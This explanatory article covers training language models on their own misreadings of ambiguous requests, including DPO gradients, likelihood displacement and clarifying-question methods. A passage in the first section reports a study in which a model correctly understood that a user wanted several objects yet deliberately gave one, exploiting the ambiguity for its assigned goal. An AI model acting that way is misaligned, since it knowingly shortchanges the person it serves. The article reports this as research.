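# Training on a model's own misreadings of what people want

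## What a misreading is and how it becomes a training example

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can finish a sentence but does not reliably answer a question, so developers fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Each example pairs a request with a good response, and training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make such a response more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes fine-tuning on these demonstrations as the base of a model's ability to follow instructions. Later stages use people's preferences between responses, or rewards for answers that a program can check.

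A misreading is a model's response to a request other than the one the person had in mind. Developers can collect misreadings and use them as negative examples, which are responses that training makes less likely. It is less clear whether this teaches the model to understand similar requests better or only to stop giving the particular wrong answers that somebody noticed.

### Misreadings and other failures

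A response that misreads a request can still be a flawless answer to a different question. For *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues recruited 26 college students to submit ChatGPT conversations with a note on what they had wanted and how it had gone. The students reported failures in 45 of the 194 conversations that the researchers could analyze. In 15 of these, the model had answered a different question from the one the student intended. Seven involved factual errors, and one involved a refusal or a limit on what the system could do. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The coders read each student's purpose before the transcript, and they found that they could recognize most failures only with the student's note beside the conversation.

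Lack of skill is the easiest of the other failures to rule out, by restating the request so that it can be read only one way. If the model then succeeds, it had the skill and had misread the original request. If it still fails, misreading may not have been the problem.

Finer distinctions are possible when a model leaves a long record of its work. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the decisive failures of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, into nine categories. One category is for agents that form the wrong plan because they misinterpreted the user's goal, and another is for agents that depart from a correct plan. Invented information, requests for which the agent has no tool, and actions that a safety policy blocks each have their own category. Three annotators independently labeled 30 failed runs, with average agreement of 0.89 on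 Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People can apparently make these distinctions consistently, at least when they can see the full run.

Deliberate non-compliance is harder to recognize because it can look exactly like a misreading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their gold rings (or other objects) as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it chose "more than one" every time. The model had inferred the meaning correctly but acted on another reading that suited its assigned goal, so teaching it what "some" means would not fix this kind of failure.

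A request can also be ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has several possible meanings, only one of which the person intends. An underspecified request has a clear goal but lacks details the model needs to reach it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) explains the difference by splitting the work into two steps, turning the words into a formal problem and then solving it. An ambiguous request fits several formal problems, while an underspecified one fits a single problem with a missing value. In the paper's example of an underspecified request, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1, but no reading of the sentence gives x₀.

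A missing detail is often harder to notice than an ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the competing meanings of an ambiguous request are there in its wording, whereas nothing in the wording shows that a fact was omitted. A model can silently fill in a value of its own. If it assumes that Janet had a dozen eggs, it answers a different question from the one it was asked. Skill at solving problems does not prevent this. Li and colleagues found that leading models of the time picked the right clarifying question in only 40 to 50 percent of logic and planning problems, and struggled even when they could solve the complete version.

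### The film request

The request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" will serve as an example throughout. It is ambiguous because the budget may apply to both genres (the "high" reading) or to thrillers only (the "low" reading). Linguists call this an attachment ambiguity, since the phrase about the budget can attach to the whole list or only to the last item. The request comes from Ambrosia, a collection of ambiguous questions about databases, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses it to illustrate a method for training models to list several readings.

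The model's task is to translate the request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The conditions for the two readings differ by one pair of brackets, because SQL evaluates AND before OR:

```
Both genres:     (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20
Thrillers only:  genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20
```

Suppose the person means the condition on cost to apply only to thrillers, but the model applies it to horror films too. The database holds four films: a horror film that cost 5 million, a horror film that cost 20 million, a thriller that cost 20 million and a thriller that cost 90 million. The person wants the first three, but the model returns only the two that cost 20 million. Both belong in the answer, so the only sign of the mistake is that the 5 million horror film is missing. Someone who does not already know the database could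 easily accept the result.

Models have strongly favored this reading. In *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), Llama 3-70B chose the high reading in more than 97 percent of the attachment cases for which it produced at least one valid query. The restriction to those cases matters because the same model wrote a correct query for fewer than a quarter of the *unambiguous* attachment questions. Much of its trouble with attachment questions was difficulty with SQL, and newer models are far more capable. The 97 percent also measures bias, not error, because *AMBROSIA* accepts both readings as valid, and the high one is a misreading only when the person meant the low one.

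### Who can label the answer as wrong

Labeling a misreading therefore requires some knowledge of the person's meaning beyond the sentence itself. Human annotators can supply part of it. Saparina and Lapata hired annotators for Ambrosia who were native English speakers and knew SQL or had managed databases. The annotators wrote the ambiguous questions, then spelled out each reading in unambiguous words. This gives a list of possible meanings, but a developer who wants a wrong answer must still record which one the person intended, for instance from the reply to a clarifying question. In the film example, the person replies that the budget applies only to thrillers.

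An automatic check takes less effort. It runs the model's query and a reference query for the intended reading, then compares the results, so differently worded queries with the same effect both pass. The check cannot detect a misreading when both readings return the same result, as they would if every horror film in the database had cost 20 million. Ambrosia guarded against this by running the queries for each question and confirming that the results were distinct and not empty.

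The user's next message may also contain the correction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and complains that the answer should have been "YES or NO only". Such messages take no extra effort to collect, but training on them gives uneven results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped models on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. Often the user never sends a correction. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses the term "silent mismatch" for conversations in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's and neither party remarks on it, and finds the pattern extremely common. The film list with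 one title missing would fit this description.

Finally, the model can judge its own answer. This needs no human labor, but the model has the same habits when it judges as when it answers. A model that applies the budget to both genres when it writes the query may do so again when it checks the query, and then it accepts the wrong answer.

### From wrong answer to training example

Each method below can start from the model's own answers. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples from those probabilities, so the same request can produce different responses on different runs. Responses from the model's current version are called on-policy, while text from people, other models or older versions is called off-policy. "Policy" is the field's word for the model that generates the responses.

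Penalizing a mistake that the model would never make does little to change its behavior, so it helps to take negative examples from the model itself. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by using responses sampled from the model, which by construction are ones it gives high probability. It is less settled how much such on-policy data matters in general. Lambert recounts that work on the open model Tülu 3 in 2024 pointed to a need for at least some on-policy responses, whereas the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred responses from a large model and rejected ones from a very small one, on the theory that the contrast between the two matters more than their origin. Another reason to train on misreadings is that they are usually plausible. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible wrong answers raised accuracy more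 than irrelevant or unrelated ones.

In self-critique, the model receives the request and its own query again, with an instruction to judge whether the query does what the person wanted. Suppose it concludes that the budget should cover thrillers alone and rewrites the query without the brackets. The developer can fine-tune the model on the rewritten query, or use the verdict to mark the original as a negative example. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a finer-grained relative of this method, in which the model sees the user's next message and scores each token of its earlier answer again:

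A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, y_i the token in question, y_<i the tokens before it, x the conversation so far and o the user's next message. If the user writes that the budget was only for the thrillers, the opening bracket should become less probable in hindsight. Its score is negative, so training lowers its probability. Tokens whose probability hardly changes in hindsight get a score near zero, so training has little effect on them.

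A preference pair consists of a preferred response and a rejected response to the same request. Here, the thrillers-only query is preferred and the model's both-genres query is rejected. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues begin with rejected responses from a stronger model and replace them during training with the trained model's own failures. A classifier checks whether the model chose correctly between asking a question and giving an answer. If the model was right to ask, another model plays the user until the conversation ends. The model's response becomes the rejected one if it chose wrongly or its final answer is bad. With this method, the preferred response to the film request could be a question about the budget instead of a query, which would teach the model to ask but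 not which reading to pick.

In rejection sampling, the developer draws many responses to each request (usually 10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), scores them, and fine-tunes the model on the best. For the film request, an automatic check would keep the thrillers-only queries and discard the others. Plain rejection sampling therefore discards the misreading, while self-critique and preference pairs can train on it directly. But if a strongly biased model misread the request in 97 of every 100 attempts, a batch of 20 would contain no correct query more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), and the request would then add nothing to the training data. If a learned scoring model replaced the check and the developer kept the top response to every request, a batch of 20 misreadings would instead add one of them to the training data as an example to imitate.

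### Repair and suppression

After any of these procedures, the model may well give the right answer to the film request it was trained on, and that answer looks the same whether the training produced repair or suppression. Repair means that the model now infers the intended meaning correctly, including in requests unlike those in its training data. Suppression makes particular wrong outputs rarer, but the model still tends to misread requests.

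Researchers studying other unwanted behavior have met the same difficulty. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) judges a treatment by how much it reduces the behavior immediately, whether the behavior returns after more training, and whether the model keeps its general abilities. The further training uses either the kind of data that first induced the behavior or ordinary reasoning problems. A return after reasoning problems would be stronger evidence against the treatment, because the kind of data that first induced the behavior could presumably teach it even to a repaired model.

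A transfer test checks how the trained model handles kinds of request that were not in its training data. After training on requests about films and budgets, a test might ask for "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", which has the same ambiguity in a relative clause. A more distant test is another Ambrosia question, "What activities does each gym offer?", which may call for a separate list per gym or for the activities that all gyms share. A correct answer is stronger evidence of transfer when the new request differs more from the training requests. But a model that has only learned to attach every phrase to the nearest noun will also get new attachment questions right whenever the person means the phrase to describe that noun alone.

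The counterpart test catches that shortcut by using a similar request for which the penalized reading is correct, such as "Show horror films and thrillers, both with a 20M budget". A repaired model brackets the two genres together, so the budget applies to both. A model that has learned to avoid that bracketing returns the 5 million horror film, and a model that has learned to ask about everything asks a needless question. Choi and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their experiments with ambiguous tax rules, repeating every rule with the tax rates swapped. A model that always brackets the rule the same way therefore averages halfway between the better and worse outcomes, and only a model that changes its reading to suit its interest does better.

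Training on negative examples can make a model much worse at cases where the discouraged behavior would be right, though the evidence for this concerns sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's objections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach models to keep a correct answer when the user merely insisted that it was wrong. They then tested whether the models would correct a wrong answer when the next message contained evidence for the right one. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B wrongly gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it rightly corrected itself fell by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the evidence came as the user's own claim. A developer who measured only the first rate would have judged the training a success. The same model showed this kind of trade-off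 on three of the four datasets.

Behavioral tests can cover only so many requests, so the model's internals should be examined as well. Ma and colleagues identified the model components that contributed most to unjustified surrender and those that contributed most to justified correction, and found that the two sets overlapped substantially. This helps explain why training against one behavior damaged the other. For the film request, evidence of suppression would be that the model still forms the both-genres reading internally but a later step in the computation keeps it out of the answer. In a repaired model, the internal reading itself would change with what the person meant.

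## What a penalty does to a model's probabilities

The probabilities of all possible responses to a request add up to one, so training that makes a wrong response less likely must make other responses more likely. The person who asked for films benefits only if the right query is one of them.

### Penalizing a single response

A model gives every option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

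p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of option i and p_i is its probability. In a real model the options are tokens, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This example uses three whole responses to the film request as the options to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the developer penalizes a wrong response y by training the model to lower p_y. Differentiating the softmax shows how p_y depends on each logit:

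∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y (1 − p_y)

∂p_y/∂z_v = −p_y p_v, for every other response v

Training moves each logit against its derivative. With a step size of 1, the wrong response's logit falls by p_y(1 − p_y), and the logit of every other response v rises by p_y p_v, in proportion to that response's own probability. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for single tokens in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

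Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the both-genres query, 0.25 to a clarifying question and 0.05 to the thrillers-only query. The person wants thrillers only, so the developer penalizes the both-genres query once.

| Response | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both genres (wrong) | 0.70 | −0.210 | 0.62 |
| Clarifying question | 0.25 | +0.175 | 0.32 |
| Thrillers only (right) | 0.05 | +0.035 | 0.06 |

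The wrong query's probability falls by about 0.08, and 92 percent of that goes to the question. The penalty doesn't indicate which of the other two responses is better, so the split depends on the model's existing tendencies. Repeating the penalty makes the imbalance worse. After eight penalties in a row, the probabilities are about 0.12 for the wrong query, 0.84 for the question and 0.049 for the right query. The right query's probability peaks at 0.065 after the third penalty and then declines, because the question's logit rises so much faster. The misreading has mostly gone, but the model is slightly less likely than at the start to write the query the person wanted.

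A question is at least a reasonable reply to this request. If the second most likely response had been a query that left out the budget, the same arithmetic would have favored that query.

The formula also explains why on-policy negative examples work better than mistakes the model would almost never make. The push on the wrong response's logit is 0.21 when its probability is 0.70, but only 0.001 when its probability is 0.001. On-policy penalties also stop once the model stops making the mistakes.

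The push is also weak when a misreading's probability is close to 1. At 0.97 the push is 0.029, about a seventh of the push at 0.70. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it protects things the model is rightly sure of, such as grammar, when they appear in a wrong answer, but it protects deeply ingrained misreadings equally well.

Many training methods, DPO included, work with the logarithm of the probability instead. Taking the logarithm divides the derivatives by p_y, so the wrong response's logit falls by 1 − p_y and each other logit rises by its p_v. The push no longer fades as the response becomes improbable, and it never ends on its own, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this missing lower limit, along with the lack of a target, among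 the reasons penalties are harder to analyze than ordinary training.

### The DPO loss

A preference pair supplies a target. For a request x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The model being trained is π, and the reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before training. Each logarithm measures how far training has moved one response from its original probability. The function σ turns the difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference; a common value is 0.1. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls as training raises the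 probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, has three parts:

∇L = −β · σ(r_l − r_w) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Here r_w and r_l are the two scaled logarithms from the loss. Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets makes the preferred response more likely and the second makes the rejected one less likely. The weight σ(r_l − r_w) is one half at the start, approaches 1 if the model has moved the wrong way on this pair, and approaches 0 once the preferred response has gained a wide margin. In practice, training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

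In the film example, with three separate logits, a DPO step raises the thrillers-only query's logit, lowers the both-genres query's logit by the same amount and leaves the question's logit unchanged. If the step lowers the both-genres logit by 0.21, as before, the probabilities become about 0.65 for both genres, 0.28 for the question and 0.07 for thrillers only. The thrillers-only query, which is the right reading, now gets 37 percent of the probability that the both-genres query loses, instead of 8 percent.

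The penalty half of DPO may also behave differently from a penalty used alone. Wang and colleagues took the final answers of a DPO-trained model as targets, then measured whether each half of the loss pushed toward them at earlier points in training. For new requests of the same kind as the training data, most of the push came from the preferred responses. For related requests from a different dataset, the penalties at first pushed away from the final answers and later pushed toward them. This suggests that penalties affect how a model handles unfamiliar requests. But because the targets were the model's own final answers, the result does not show whether those answers reflected better readings of the requests.

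### When the preferred response loses too

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred response changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose training cuts the probability of the rejected both-genres query from 0.70 to 0.007 and that of the preferred thrillers-only query from 0.05 to 0.005, so that the model asks a question almost every time. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the preferred query is now a tenth as likely as before. The loss would also be 0.585 if the model gave the both-genres query a probability of 0.44, the thrillers-only query 0.31 and the question 0.25. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimizes the loss almost regardless of what happens to the preferred one.

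This could not happen with three separate logits, because a DPO step raises the preferred response's logit more than any other. In a neural network, though, all responses depend on the same parameters, and a change that lowers one can drag down another. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that the change in the preferred response's probability after one small step is proportional to

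‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The first term is the preferred response's own push upward. The second is the part of the penalty that spills over onto it. If the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough, the spillover wins and the preferred response becomes less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show it in models trained on a single request with one-word answers. When they taught the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They attribute this to how a model computes each token's logit, which is by comparing its internal state with a vector stored for that token. Training on the pair moves the state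 along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words have in common cancels out, including most of what makes them negative, and the remaining direction can favor a word with the opposite meaning.

The effect also appeared in a more realistic experiment, even though the pairs were on-policy. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe request in a set twice, then trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70 percent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

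Razin and colleagues found that a score based on the model's internal vectors ranked groups of training pairs perfectly by how much probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this displacement. Pairs built from misreadings may be at risk because their two responses can be as alike as the two film queries, but a developer would have to compute the score for the film pair to know. Displacement is probably more harmful for database queries than for chat, since few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this reason for earlier findings that DPO harms mathematics and reasoning.

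Methods that sample fresh responses throughout training have a milder version of the problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each problem, rewards the right ones and penalizes the wrong ones. On some problems, the right answers barely gained probability or even lost it, because the wrong answers were often nearly correct and the penalty also fell on the steps they shared with the right ones. Removing the penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3 percent. Reducing them only on the shared steps worked better. For the film request, that would mean penalizing the brackets but not the genre names.

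Displacement doesn't always make a model's answers worse. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the lost probability. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, while that of the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10. This helps explain why DPO often improves a model's writing even as the preferred responses in its training data become less likely. The model can replace an unlikely word in a long answer with a synonym, but changing a single bracket in the film query can change which films it returns.

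### Proposed corrections

The simplest correction is to choose the pairs more carefully. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar responses by their score, training raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred response. Cho and colleagues explain that, at common settings, the added term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the training becomes mostly imitation. They propose a loss that limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. For a single pair, it guarantees that the preferred response keeps a chosen fraction of its original probability as long as every step reduces the loss. With that fraction set at one half, the probability of the thrillers-only query could not fall below 0.025.

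Im and colleagues instead penalize any change in the pair's combined probability. In the film example, the two queries start with 0.75 between them, so probability taken from the wrong one would go mainly to the right one, and the question would stay near 0.25. (Their actual method adjusts for response length.) In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how DPO measures distance from the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss is consistent with a solution in which each of the two responses keeps at most 37 percent of its original probability, provided some response outside the data is at least as good. They propose a different measure, under which this decline is no longer guaranteed.

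Other corrections address penalties on responses that are already improbable. Such a penalty achieves little, and it raises the logit of the model's most likely response the most. Many such penalties concentrate probability on that response at the expense of everything else, which researchers call the squeezing effect. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it in Pythia-410M, a small model, trained on conversations with an assistant. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 and that of preferred ones by 11.90, and raised that of the most likely output by 5.85. They compared several remedies, including their own, which weakens the penalty once the average probability of a rejected response's tokens drops below about 0.1.

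| Method | What it changes | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | More supervised training first | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | Weaker penalty on every pair | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | Fixed target for the gap between responses | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | Fixed target for each response's score | +1.03 | −3.02 |
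| Gate-DPO | Weaker penalty on improbable responses only | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The numbers are changes in log-probability. Weakening only the penalties on improbable responses helped, whereas weakening every penalty made little difference. This supports using on-policy negative examples, since a response the model has just produced is less likely to be improbable. The gap between preferred and rejected responses would have been a poor guide, because plain DPO had one of the largest gaps in the comparison.

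### Satisfying the loss without reading the request

All of these corrections protect the preferred responses in the training data. None of them requires the model to pay attention to the request. The DPO loss compares two responses to the same request and never compares two requests. Suppose that in every training pair the rejected query brackets the two genres together and the preferred one does not. The model could then learn to penalize that bracketing wherever it appears:

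π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(−k · b(y))

Here b(y) is 1 if the query has the brackets and 0 otherwise, and k is the strength of the habit. The difference inside the loss is then βk for every pair, regardless of the request, and the loss approaches zero as k grows.

With k at 3, the penalty lowers the probability of the both-genres query on the film request from 0.70 to 0.10 and raises that of the right query from 0.05 to 0.15. On the counterpart request ("both with a 20M budget"), however, the both-genres query is correct. If the untrained model gave it a probability of 0.90 there and the other two responses 0.05 each, the same penalty would lower it to 0.31, and no one could have detected the drop from the training data.

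The model can learn the same shortcut whenever the rejected responses share a feature that the preferred ones lack. If every rejected response is a guess and every preferred one is a question, the model can learn to ask about everything. Chen and colleagues' method partly protects against this, because a needless question can also be the rejected response.

Pairs that swap the request close the route. *IOPO* (2024), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, takes two requests x₁ and x₂ with their correct responses y₁ and y₂. It trains the model to favor the matched combinations over the mismatched ones. If r(x, y) is the score that the model gives a response to a request, the quantity to increase is

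[ r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) ] − [ r(x₁, y₂) + r(x₂, y₁) ]

If the score depends on the response alone, each response appears once on each side, so the total is exactly zero. For example, scoring responses with brackets lower, by any amount, doesn't change the total. It can rise above zero only if the score depends on how the request and the response fit together.

Ordinary DPO gets the same protection if the data include one pair in which the thrillers-only query is preferred to the both-genres query and another in which the preference is reversed. Learning to favor one query regardless of the request then lowers the loss on one pair but raises it at least as much on the other, so the average loss cannot fall below its starting value of 0.693.

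Even so, the model may use very little of the request. In the film example, it could learn to add brackets when the request contains the word "both" and leave them out otherwise. Swapped pairs also work only if the requests differ in a way that shows what each person meant. If two people type the same ambiguous sentence but mean different things, the model can't learn to tell them apart unless the earlier conversation gives a clue.

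### The argument that negative feedback is enough

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues for relying much more on penalties. It offers no new experiments, but starts from Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on penalties alone matched standard methods on mathematics problems, and proposes a general explanation. In this account, what makes one response better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want, and no finite set of comparisons can capture all of that. But errors are separate and checkable, since a false statement is false in every context. Developers can therefore list the errors, and each prohibition permanently removes some bad responses. After enough prohibitions, almost any remaining response is acceptable. The model doesn't need to be taught what is right because its original training on text already supplies that.

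The argument works best for the errors Cheng uses as examples, such as naming Paris as the capital of Germany or ignoring a required format. It works less well for misreadings. The both-genres query is wrong for one film request and right for its counterpart, so a prohibition has to specify the request as well as the response, and there is no limit to the requests people can make. An automatic check doesn't need a list of prohibitions, but it does need the intended query, and a developer who has that query could train the model on it instead.

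A later penalty can also partly undo an earlier one. Cheng claims that adding a prohibition never allows what an earlier one ruled out, which is true of a list of rules but not of a softmax. After the eight penalties described earlier, the model asks a question 84 percent of the time. If the developer then penalizes the question too, the probability of the already penalized both-genres query rises from 12 to 14 percent, while that of the right reading rises by less than one percentage point. Continued penalties on both wrong responses would eventually make the right one the most likely, but only if someone recognizes every likely wrong response as wrong.

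The assumption that the right answer is already likely matters even more. If the thrillers-only query had started at 0.25 and the question at 0.05, the same eight penalties would have raised the right reading to 0.84. Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining what a model already knows, and recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge of the task.

Training with correct examples can still strengthen an error that isn't penalized. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small model and ran DPO with five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected. They left the model's most likely output out of both sets. As intended, the correct answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but the omitted output also became more likely, which reinforces an error if that output is wrong.

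A developer can check for this risk before training by sampling many responses to each request and counting how often each reading appears. If the right reading is the most common after the misreading, penalties alone have a fair chance of making it more common. If it hardly ever appears, the developer needs to supply it, as a preferred response or as an example to imitate. Cheng accepts that helpfulness may be hard to define by prohibitions, and this seems to apply to working out what a person meant by an ambiguous request.

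## Experiments with preference pairs made from the model's own wrong guesses

A preference pair can supply the right response when a model rarely produces it by itself. An early example for ambiguous requests is Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that uses a model's own failures to teach it when to ask a clarifying question. Two methods from October and November 2026 have the same aim but also measure how much each possible question helps.

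### How ACT builds its pairs

ACT starts from recorded conversations in which each reply is labeled "answer" or "clarify". The recorded reply becomes the preferred response. A stronger model, Gemini Ultra 1.0 in the experiments, writes a reply of the opposite kind, which becomes the first rejected response. For the film request, the recorded reply might be a question about the budget, and Gemini would write a query based on a guess.

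During training, ACT updates these pairs with the model's own responses. If a response makes the wrong choice between asking and answering, it replaces the rejected response in the pair. If the choice is right, ACT runs the conversation to its end with a simulated user and compares the final answer with the recorded one. The whole exchange then replaces the preferred response if the answer is good, or the rejected response if it is bad. ACT then trains the model on the updated pair with a DPO step.

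If the model guesses the both-genres query, the guess becomes the rejected response immediately. If it asks which decade the films should come from, it passes the first check, because asking was the right choice. But the reply won't specify what the budget applies to, so the model will probably write the wrong query, in which case the whole exchange will become the rejected response.

ACT uses a label to determine whether a request is ambiguous, rather than inferring it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' labels are often noisy and that a model trained on them can learn to ask unnecessary questions.

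### Results with 50 to 250 conversations

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B-β, a small open model, on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports. In one, the user asks for IMFT's total liabilities, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. After ordinary fine-tuning on 50 conversations, the model gave the 2019 figure, $909. After training with ACT on 50 conversations, it asked which year the user meant and then gave the correct 2018 figure, $1,305.

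| Conversations | Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fine-tuning | 86.7 | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| 50 | Ordinary DPO | 84.3 | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| 50 | ACT | 91.8 | 82.2 | 57.2 |
| 100 | Fine-tuning | 90.6 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| 100 | Ordinary DPO | 85.6 | 61.3 | 39.7 |
| 100 | ACT | 92.2 | 86.0 | 57.4 |
| 250 | Fine-tuning | 93.1 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| 250 | Ordinary DPO | 93.5 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
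| 250 | ACT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

Accuracy is how often the model chose correctly between asking and answering. Macro F1 averages separate scores for the two choices, so a model cannot do well by always answering. The last column shows how closely the final answer matched the correct one when the model asked a question first.

ACT helped most when data were scarce. Its accuracy lead over fine-tuning had shrunk from 5.1 points to 1.7 with 250 conversations. Its lead over ordinary DPO is weak evidence for the value of the model's own mistakes, because the DPO pairs differed from ACT's in two ways. Both responses came from Gemini models, with the larger model's response always preferred, and nothing ensured that one response asked a clarifying question while the other answered the user.

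A further experiment with 50 conversations separates these effects. When Chen and colleagues kept the contrast between asking and answering but never added the model's own responses, macro F1 was 74.8, compared with 69.0 for fine-tuning, but the score after asking was 40.5, compared with 43.5. Adding the model's own responses, but judging only the choice between asking and answering, raised the two scores to 81.4 and 50.1. Simulating the rest of the conversation raised them to 82.2 and 57.2. Training on the model's own failures therefore helped with both skills, while simulation mainly helped the model use the reply to its question.

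The results were weaker on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about reading passages. With 250 conversations, ordinary DPO was more accurate than ACT (88.0 against 86.2). But DPO's macro F1 was 46.8, the same score a model would get by never asking for clarification if 88 percent of the questions needed none. ACT's 53.3 was not much better, so neither method taught the model to recognize ambiguity well on this dataset.

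### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

The usual way of collecting preferences may teach models to guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that annotators normally compare responses without seeing what happens next. A complete answer then looks more helpful than a question, even if the answer assumes a reading that many people didn't intend.

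The proposed alternative is double-turn preferences, in which an annotator replies to the model's question and sees the answer that follows before judging. Several annotators with different readings of the same request do this, and the response that satisfies the most of them is preferred. A tie goes to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Suppose two of three people want the budget to apply only to thrillers and one wants it to apply to both genres. A query that applies the budget to both genres satisfies one of them, whereas a question about the budget can satisfy all three if the model uses their replies correctly.

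The annotators were simulated. Zhang et al. took their data from real search questions for which several people had supplied answers, and each distinct answer stood for one user. A fine-tuned model wrote six clarifying questions for each request, so the rejected responses were its own. The researchers then trained on the same responses with two sets of labels. One set came from a reward model (a model that scores responses) trained on 3.8 million ordinary single-turn preferences, and the other came from simulated double-turn conversations. The scores below measure how well the final answers matched those the users expected.

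| Model | Fine-tuning only | Single-turn labels | Double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that looking one exchange ahead produces more useful questions. It is weaker evidence about misreadings, because scores also rose on questions that human annotators considered unambiguous (from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2). The simulated user knew the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints. The researchers discarded replies that included the answer itself, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it.

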